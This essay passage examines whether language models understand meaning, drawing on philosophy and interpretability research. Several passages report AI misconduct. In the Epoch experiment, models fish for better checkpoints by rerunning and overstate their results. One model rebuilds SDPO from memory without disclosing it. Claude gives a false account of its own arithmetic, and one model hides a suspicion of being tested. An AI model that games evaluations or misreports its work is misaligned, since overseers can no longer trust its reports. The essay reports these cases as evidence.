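To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that Sita's statement was false, although her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat. Her intention, rather than the most reasonable interpretation, therefore settled what she said. They extend this from ambiguous words to all words, since sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves and a speaker has to use them according to a particular set of conventions. Sita has the required intention if her concept of the animal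 explains why she said "bat", even if she had no conscious plan.

In support of the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model works on tokens, which often do not correspond to words. The same kind of network can be trained on protein sequences or brain scans. They think a language model cannot tell that its numbers stand for language, and at most has beliefs about which tokens follow which. They compare its output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell a sentence, which readers treat as if someone had written it. They call this "ersatz" meaning, and accept that people can learn true things from it.

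The second premise relies on a doubtful account of how models work. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about animals or sport. This is true only of the first step. Attention then changes the word's vector to suit the context. If the changed vector explains why the model goes on to write about wings rather than cricket, the model comes close to meeting their own test for an implicit intention. They also use the task a network was trained on to infer what it has learned, the mistake Keller and Eisenmann warned against. Researchers can examine a network to find out whether it has states that work like concepts.

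The ant is also a poor comparison, since its trail is an accident and it could not answer questions about what it had written. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest comparing a model to a photocopier instead. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning even though the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy has meaning because it preserves what its author wrote, whereas a model does not just reproduce its training text. This is a fair answer, but it commits them to saying that OpenAI's unit distance proof was meaningless until people read it.

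### Answering questions as evidence of belief

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view, arguing in a 2021 book that a system's word can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information it received about that word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this view, a model could refer to the wrong person. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and if the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, the model would be referring to him even when it told another Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could avoid this result by accepting that the conversation helps determine which Muhammad the model means, as it does when people talk.

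*Going Whole Hog* (2025) argues that models like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, intentions and understanding, leaving aside whether they are conscious. It starts from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions. It reasons that answering a question correctly is evidence of knowledge, that knowledge requires belief, and that acting requires intention. The paper holds that dismissing all this because a model is "just" predicting tokens is a mistake, much like denying that people have beliefs because their brains are just cells exchanging signals.

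Block's lookup table is a problem for this argument because the table would also appear to answer questions. If "answering" only means producing a suitable reply, the table answers questions without knowing anything. If it means more, critics will deny that models do it. Cappelen and Dever can say that apparent answers are good evidence of knowledge unless we learn something that undermines that evidence, such as that the machine is looking up its replies. That is reasonable, but it means that how a model works does matter to whether it has beliefs.

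### Pictures, tools and what remains of the octopus

The leading models of 2026 learn from images and sound as well as text. Captioned photographs connect words to pictures, a connection that Bender and Koller left out of their example about jumping dogs, and models now routinely answer questions about pictures. By Bender and Koller's own account, such a model could learn some meaning. But its learning may be uneven. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models with vision have struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and that many of these models' known weaknesses persist.

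Many models also use tools. A model that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback on its use of "delete" and "file". Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the premise of the octopus argument, but add that the feedback mostly reaches the model as text and changes its weights only if developers use it for further training. They know of no test of whether using tools in this way changes how a model represents words.

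Edmonds (2024), in *Thought experiment 1*, quotes the philosopher Tim Crane as saying that if one gives the Chinese room legs, a nose, hands and ears, it becomes "less obvious" that it cannot understand. Searle thought that such additions would only supply more symbols. Mollo and Millière hold that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer to things. The mirror-image world supports their claim that these are not sufficient. A mirror-image camera there would record the same numbers as a camera here, so even pictures do not distinguish left from right by their structure. The same is true of eyes, so if this showed that a model could not refer to the left side of something, it would show that people could not either.

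Someone who accepts all this can still defend a narrower version of the octopus argument. A model that had learned only from text, with no feedback, would have no direct contact with coconuts, and its words could refer to them only through the people who wrote about them. Bender and Koller also defined meaning in terms of communicative intents. A captioned photograph can show a model what a word applies to, but that doesn't establish that the model intends to communicate anything.

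Fenoglio (2026) gives a more recent version of this defence in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that only the people in a conversation with a language model take responsibility for its output and decide whether it is correct and whether it counts as a reason or evidence. Someone who makes a claim can be challenged on it and lose credibility if it is false. Fenoglio holds that a model is not part of this practice and that better performance could not change this, though future institutions perhaps could. This would explain why Bender thinks a model's "yes" differs from B's in the umbrella example, since B can be held to that answer.

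Fenoglio is right that people remain responsible for how they use a model's output. But if institutions could give a model the standing it lacks, that standing is not a fact about what the model understands. Nobody holds a two-year-old to a promise, yet she may know what "milk" means. Speakers may need to be accountable in order to promise, or even assert, something without needing to be accountable in order to understand the words.

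## What language models compute inside, 2022 to 2026

People who doubt that a language model means anything by its words often call it "just a next-token predictor". In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that such models work by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper replied in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) that this describes only the first stage of training. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old model that had gone through only that stage. Instead of answering, GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented remark about the first president to resign under fire. Today's assistants answer the question, and can do so in verse if asked.

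A reader objected below the article that a model remains a next-token predictor after every stage of training, because the later stages only shift the probabilities. The reader is right about the output, since a current model still assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step. But people also speak one word at a time, which reveals very little about how they arrive at their words. Whether a model is shallow depends on how it produces the probabilities, and knowing the stages of its training doesn't show that.

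In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander argues that critics confuse the goal that shaped a system with the way the system works. Like Keller and Eisenmann, he compares training with evolution, but he draws a closer parallel with predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by predicting what it will sense next and adjusting itself when it is wrong. A child may learn to add partly because adding is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but that doesn't mean an adult who adds is merely predicting a teacher.

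Alexander's example of what happens inside a model is breaking lines in fixed-width text, which is a next-token prediction task. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters already on the line as positions on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. This method measures the line and has little in common with a record of which tokens tend to come before a line break.

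The reply is correct as far as it goes, but it does not show which mechanism a network uses. If the goal does not fix the mechanism, a network could meet the goal with sophisticated machinery or with a collection of shortcuts, since training favours whatever lowers the loss. A sceptic can also accept that the machinery exists and deny that it amounts to much. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* defends machine intelligence but also sets out the best opposing views. Its sceptic holds that training on human conversation may produce "a simulator of discourse rather than an agent who discourses".

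### Reading a state and changing it

When a network processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separate program that researchers train to read some fact from these numbers. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 experiment in which Bürger and colleagues gave true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small language model, and trained a probe to use the activations to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. The probe classified 94% of new statements correctly. Keller and Eisenmann infer that a model that gives a wrong answer may still have computed internally which statements are true.

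A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Tree rings similarly record past rainfall, but they may play no part in when the tree flowers. A powerful probe may even compute part of the answer itself, from information that the network never combined. Researchers check for this by running the same kind of probe on an untrained network, which still carries information from the input but has learned nothing.

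To test whether a network uses a state, researchers have to change it and watch the output. Suppose they alter the activations so that the probe's output changes from "true" to "false". If the model then answers as if the statement were false, the state has a causal role. If the answer stays the same, the probe was detecting a state the network doesn't use. This test can also mislead, because a large enough change may push the network into a condition that never arises in normal use. In the best experiments, researchers therefore predict exactly what the altered output should be, since a network that was merely malfunctioning would be unlikely to produce it.

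### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods to test whether a language model learns only "surface statistics". They chose Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to enclose a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. Each move was a token for a square, such as E3. The training data did not include the rules, a picture of the board, or the fact that E3 is next to E4.

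Continuing a list with a legal move requires knowing the current colour of the discs, which may have changed several times during the game. On new games, Othello-GPT's preferred move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues ruled out memorisation as the explanation by training another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the new copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

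They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The best of these were wrong 1.7% of the time, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time. For the intervention, the researchers changed the activations so that the probe reported one disc differently, for example a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. This changes which moves are legal. They counted an error whenever the network's list of likely moves included an illegal one or left out a legal one:

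| Altered position | Average errors if the network had ignored the change | Average errors after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Could arise in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not arise in any legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is especially hard to explain as recall, because no sequence of legal moves leads to those positions. The network could not have stored the right continuations, so it computed them from the altered board.

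Li and colleagues had needed complicated probes to find the colours of the discs, because simple ones, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that simple probes worked when trained to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is. Simple probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6% accuracy, against 75% for "black" and "white". Each category corresponded to a direction in the space of activations, so the researchers could change a disc's owner by adding a single vector. The network then made an average of 0.10 errors.

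Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned similar features of the board. Without labelled examples, they matched these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a simple probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello network. This suggests that much of the board takes little computation to recover, which is another reason to rely more on interventions than on a probe's accuracy.

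These networks also use more than the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onward, the legal moves often appeared in earlier layers of Othello-GPT than the board did, which should not happen if the network always works out the board first. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough to predict them. Changing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions at this stage, which suggests that it runs a shortcut alongside the fuller calculation of the board.

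Othello is a microworld of the kind Dreyfus criticised in the 1970s, with exact rules and nothing relevant outside the board. Success at Othello does not show that a model can represent an ordinary conversation or a kitchen. But Othello-GPT learned to represent the board during training, whereas the designers of the old microworlds wrote the relevant facts into their programs.

### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

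Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a task simple enough for them to work out nearly the whole mechanism. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112. Sums above 112 wrap around, so 57 + 80 gives 137 − 113 = 24. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

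A lookup table could give the right answer for the training pairs only. The trained network gets nearly every pair right because it treats numbers as angles. At what the researchers call frequency 1, each hour turns a clock hand by 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. At frequency 14, each hour turns the hand 14 times as far. To add two numbers, the network adds the angles and finds the hour whose angle matches the total:

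| | Angle at frequency 1 | Angle at frequency 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 181.6° | 22.3° |
| 80 | 254.9° | 328.1° |
| Total, less any full turn | 76.5° | 350.4° |
| 24 | 76.5° | 350.4° |
| 25 | 79.6° | 35.0° |

The network has no protractor, so it stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

At frequency 1, this gives (−1.000)(−0.261) − (−0.028)(−0.965) = 0.234, which is the cosine of 76.5°. A similar rule gives the sine. For each possible answer *c*, the network then turns the hand back by the angle for *c* and takes the cosine of the remaining angle. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this step as checking whether undoing the rotation for *c* cancels the rotation for the sum. The rotations cancel exactly for 24, which gets the highest possible score of 1.

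A single frequency would not separate the answers well. At frequency 1, the wrong answer 25 is only 3.19 degrees out and scores 0.998, while the correct answer 24 scores 1. The network mainly used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 24 scores 5 and 25 scores about −2, because at most of these frequencies the two answers point in very different directions.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise.

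In its first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the answers and failed on other pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually developed the rotation method, although its results on both sets of pairs barely changed. Then the memorised answers faded, and performance on the unfamiliar pairs rose to nearly 100%. The cause seems to be a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks the network's parameters, because the rotation method needs smaller parameters than memorisation does. When the researchers left out this part and anything like it, the network only memorised the answers.

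This is direct evidence that a training goal does not determine the mechanism a network learns. The same network, with the same goal and equally good results on its training pairs, first looked up memorized answers and later calculated them. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers had also found that changing the training settings could lead networks to add in different ways.

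Multiplication on the same clock looked much less tidy, and some researchers concluded that networks handle it by a different and less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had looked for a pattern with the wrong mathematical tool. With a more suitable one, it finds that a network trained to multiply on the 113-hour clock turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does with logarithms. A seven-hour clock makes this easier to follow. There 3² = 9 gives 2 and 3³ = 27 gives 6, so one can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents 2 and 3. The result, 3⁵ = 243, gives 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. Researchers had made the same mistake with the black and white discs in Othello, where they took their failure to find a pattern to mean that there was none.

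### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model trained on ordinary language may not work the way toy networks do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Its individual neurons often responded to several unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features strengthened which others for a given piece of text, then tested their account by changing the features in Claude itself.

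Claude completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorised the sentence with its answer, there would have been no separate representation of Texas to replace. The researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one, so the model partly relied on a memorised link.

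Claude produces one token at a time, but it sometimes planned a rhyme several tokens ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they activated features for an unrelated word, such as "green", at the same point, and Claude wrote a line ending with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude does not always plan or because their method missed some cases.

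Other experiments are relevant to the claim that models process only the forms of words. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, Claude used many of the same features in all three languages, along with others that represented which language was in use. The researchers then replaced the features for "small" in each version with features for "hot" taken from an English sentence, and Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the appropriate language. The English and Chinese words for "small" have no letters in common, so the features they share cannot represent the words' form.

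### A sum and a false explanation

To add 36 and 59, Claude did two calculations at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and indicates that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a lookup table, so memorisation plays a role. But a table of single-digit pairs needs only 100 entries, while a table of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000, and Claude used the same entry for very different purposes. For example, the feature was active when Claude predicted the year of a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting the volumes from 1959 gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to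 1998. This is similar to a pupil applying a memorised addition table to a new problem.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude said that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating written explanations, but learned to do them through a separate process that gave it no access to its own workings. Someone could reasonably call the explanation mimicry, but the calculation was not mimicry.

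Claude's false account of how it adds shows that a model's description of its own reasoning is poor evidence about that reasoning, whether the description makes the model look clever or crude. It does not show that Claude failed to understand addition. The Dreyfus brothers argued that human experts also tend to explain their decisions by reciting rules they no longer follow.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their method. It gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Their copy of the model is imperfect and does not explain how attention selects which earlier tokens matter. Some interventions worked only at unnaturally high strengths. The examples show that Claude can compute in these ways, but not how often it does.

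### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Other researchers have found models that predict very well without learning the structure behind the data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns and could find valid routes between intersections, so by the usual tests they seemed to have learned the street map.

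Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the map was coherent. In a grid of streets, a driver who goes one block north and then one block east reaches the same corner, and has the same choices from there, as a driver who goes east and then north. The models often treated such pairs of routes as leading to different places. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted a model's directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some running over others in impossible directions.

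These errors did little harm on ordinary rides but mattered when something unexpected happened. When the researchers forced a detour at just 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds, whereas someone who knew the city would find another way. Models trained on random wandering coped better than those trained only on efficient routes, which suggests that the training data was part of the problem. The same paper found a coherent board in the Othello network trained on random games, but not in one trained on championship games. Othello-GPT may therefore have succeeded partly because its training data covered far more of the game than human play does.

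In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues asked a similar question about physics. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted the next positions accurately. Every orbit in the data follows a single law, Newton's, which states that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the forces on the planets, but it did so poorly. The formulas that best described its predictions made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

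A model could fail this test and still have learned a good deal about orbits, even without any concept of force. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately decades before Newton explained them. But Newton's law also covers falling apples and tides, and a system that has learned only the shapes of orbits can't be extended to them. The result fits Freeborn's view that networks often have a working model of their subject, but one that unifies little.

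The 2025 paper also studied Othello networks. When these networks reconstructed a board incorrectly, they often still got the legal next moves right, as if they had learned just enough about the board to choose a move. The earlier interventions still show that the networks use information about the board, but this result suggests that calling that information "a model of the world" can make it sound more complete than it is.

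### Bundles of shortcuts

Many of these findings point to a mechanism between a lookup table and a tidy algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that several language models do sums with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a few neurons that respond to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit it. No heuristic could do the sum alone, but together they usually produce the right answer. Claude's estimate of "near 92" and its rule for last digits work in a similar way.

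Unlike the school problem program that relied on the single cue "each", a model with thousands of partly overlapping rules can be right across a very wide range of cases, including new ones. But it isn't guaranteed to be right outside that range, and its user may get no warning when it is wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues describe how recognising a name can lead Claude to give a wrong answer. Claude declines to answer factual questions by default, but features that respond to familiar names can switch this default off. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered "Basketball". Asked about an invented person called Michael Batkin, it answered that it could not tell. But asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Recognising a name is a good sign that Claude has some information about the person, but here it partly suppressed the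 features for declining even though Claude did not have the answer.

Much of the machinery inside language models is hard to describe simply. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 experiment in which Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain what individual neurons in the older GPT-2 respond to, such as words about the military. The explanations fitted more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority. A neuron with no simple description could be part of a general method or a shortcut, so this failure does not show which is more common.

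Researchers are still far from a complete account of a large model. Lindsey and colleagues write that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of Claude's mechanisms. A newer approach translates a model's internal activations into ordinary text. Gilestro describes a 2026 example by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Changing the activations in line with a description altered the model's behaviour as predicted, and some descriptions revealed the model's suspicion of being tested, which did not appear in its output. Gilestro cautions that the field is young and that researchers still dispute its methods, including probes and feature tracing.

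### What the evidence excludes

Gilestro shows that a language model is too small to store its training text and look up the relevant passage, which is the most literal version of the lookup-table claim. The model Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text came to between 4 and 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. A table of whole conversations, like the one Block imagined, would be larger still. As Gilestro concedes, this proves only that the model compresses its training text, and an ordinary file-compression program does that without understanding anything.

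By the same calculation, models have plenty of room to store particular passages, facts and test questions, and they do store them. The direct route from Dallas to Austin and the table of single-digit sums are small examples.

Othello-GPT's moves depend on an internal representation of a board that never appeared in its training data, and Claude, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, gets to Austin by way of Texas. Both cases contradict the bolder claim that models track only which words occur together and nothing that the words describe. These are selected cases, so a critic can still hold that most of a model's output comes from cruder processes. But the critic now needs evidence about the output in question, because the way models are trained no longer supports that claim by itself.

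The experiments are consistent with the view that models rely on a large and uneven collection of partial methods, some general and some shallow. The results on taxi routes, planetary orbits and Claude's arithmetic support this view. No experiment can refute someone who calls a model statistical merely because it learned from data. But the network that adds by rotating angles is also statistical in this sense, so the label does not imply that what a network has learned is shallow.

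## What performance shows about understanding, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can trace the mechanism behind only a small part of what a large model does, so most evidence about memorisation and shortcuts still comes from its answers. Critics collect questions that a model gets right in one form and wrong in another. Defenders point to correct answers that nobody could have written down beforehand. Both are evidence about whether a model has a general method for the things it appears to know, but neither affects Searle's argument, which allows for perfect behaviour without understanding.

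### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported what they called the reversal curse. They trained models such as GPT-3 a little further on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-3 got up to 97% of questions right when they followed the word order of the training sentences, but almost none when they reversed it. GPT-4 had a milder version of the problem with real people. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Overall, it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

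The invented facts rule out the explanation that the models failed on celebrities only because people seldom write about the parents, since every invented name was equally rare in the training data. The same models could easily reverse a sentence in the prompt, so they could draw the inference but had trouble retrieving a fact from training. People have some of the same trouble when they try to recite the alphabet backwards. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta largely removed the problem by also training models on reversed text. The reversal curse is good evidence that these models stored facts in a form close to the original sentences, but it provides little evidence about whether they grasped what "mother" means.

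### Five small kiwis

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple altered problems from a popular test of primary school arithmetic. They changed the names and numbers, and in one version they added a remark that made no difference to the answer. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes an example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

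Every model did worse on problems with such a remark. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst affected model and about 17 for OpenAI's o1-preview, then one of the best. A model that has learned to subtract whenever it reads "but five of them" is using a shortcut, much like the shortcut of multiplying at the word "each". The Yale Review describes a similar case outside language that, unlike the story about the tanks, has a published source. A network learned to call skin lesions malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the dangerous ones.

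The Apple researchers did not give their altered problems to children, who also learn at school that every number in a problem is there for a reason. In a French study from around 1980, most of the young pupils who were told how many sheep and goats were on a ship, and then asked the captain's age, added the two numbers. Their answers don't show that they could not add. The kiwi result shows that the models of 2024 often chose an operation based on a problem's wording rather than the situation it described, at least when the wording was misleading.

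### Long puzzles and correct definitions

Another group at Apple, led by Parshin Shojaee, published "The Illusion of Thinking" in June 2025. They tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, using puzzles they could make harder step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

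The models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs rose. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including the method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that carries over to harder versions of a problem.

Alex Lawsen replied within days that the experiment had measured something else. The researchers required a complete list of moves, and some models stopped early with a note that the list was getting too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one for fifteen discs. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles, which are similar to the missionaries and cannibals problem, had no solution, and that the researchers had counted failures to solve them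 as errors.

Length alone explains some of the collapse. Someone who knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves correctly only 0.999¹⁰²³ = 36% of the time. But a later replication by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Lawsen had not explained everything. Models solved very large river crossings once the researchers left out the impossible ones, yet they still went wrong on towers of about eight discs, which take only 255 moves. The puzzles are fair evidence that the models of 2025 were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure, but poor evidence that they did not know the procedure, since several could state it as a program.

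Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for the opposite case, in which a model explains a concept correctly but cannot use it. They called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Seven models defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly 94% of the time. When the models then had to classify examples of those concepts, they made over half as many errors as random guessing would produce. In one case GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

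The study shows that many tests assume models fail in the same ways people do. An examiner can test a student by asking for the definition of a sonnet because few people who can define one fail to recognise one. If models fail in other ways, a correct definition is weak evidence that they understand. Their failures are also harder to interpret, because a mistake that would reveal complete ignorance in a student may have a narrower cause in a model. GPT-4o correctly judged its own rhyme, which shows that it had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it while writing the line.

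### Inventing a training method

Tests made of short questions leave out much of what people count as intelligence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a much longer test run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and told them to invent a better way to train a language model. It judged the results against SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

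Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, or 15% after Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training, apparently using techniques it already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their reports, both models overstated how good and how novel their results were.

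By the time Epoch finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, got its score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it, and still fell short of the original. A sceptic can fairly say that models did best on this task when they had something to recall. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees on tasks taken from Epoch's own work.

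However, SDPO is a demanding comparison, because Epoch picked a method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers who tried to invent one in the same time would fail to match it. On a smaller and better defined problem, training an image classifier as fast as possible on one chip, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* credits Fable 5 with the best known solution. The Epoch result is therefore better evidence about how far models are from replacing researchers than about whether they understand machine learning.

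### Easy questions, sixteen times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models get easy questions right every time. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four questions. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. One question, for example, asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. They then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which means sixteen correct answers in a row.

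The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly but managed all sixteen answers for only 86% of families on average. Some fall is inevitable, because small error rates add up. The last column below shows what would happen if each model's errors fell at random:

| Model | One answer right | All sixteen right | All sixteen, if errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
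| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models do much better than the figures in the last column, so each model tends to get the same questions wrong repeatedly rather than making errors at random. Astra, the extreme case, got nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Yet a model that failed one question in a family usually solved the other three on every try, and different companies' models often failed the same one. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version. One would expect this pattern from the mixture of partial methods that researchers have found inside networks, each of which works in most cases but fails in a few.

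People would not necessarily score close to 100% either. Kelly and colleagues had four people try one question from each family, once, without a calculator, and kept only families where at least three of the four succeeded. In those families, individual people were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models. Nobody was asked for sixteen answers, but someone who slipped at random 9% of the time would get all sixteen right in about 22% of families. The questions were also harder for models than everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues had kept only those that at least one earlier model got wrong.

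People and models have difficulty with different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all sixteen answers from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

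The mistake behind the kiwi problem has become rarer but still happens. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a famous riddle, and ignored the detail the researchers had changed. People do this too, and when four of them had to answer a question about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

### A proof that nobody could have copied

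Success on ordinary tests is hard to interpret because the test problems may have been in the model's training data. According to The Yale Review, GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Proving a theorem that nobody had proved before avoids this problem.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). It places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Claude's training text contained the hypothesis and much work on it, but no proof, because none existed. Parts of the claimed proof certainly came from that work. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it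 draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). But Claude and Levent Alpöge could not have learned from any text how to put those parts together.

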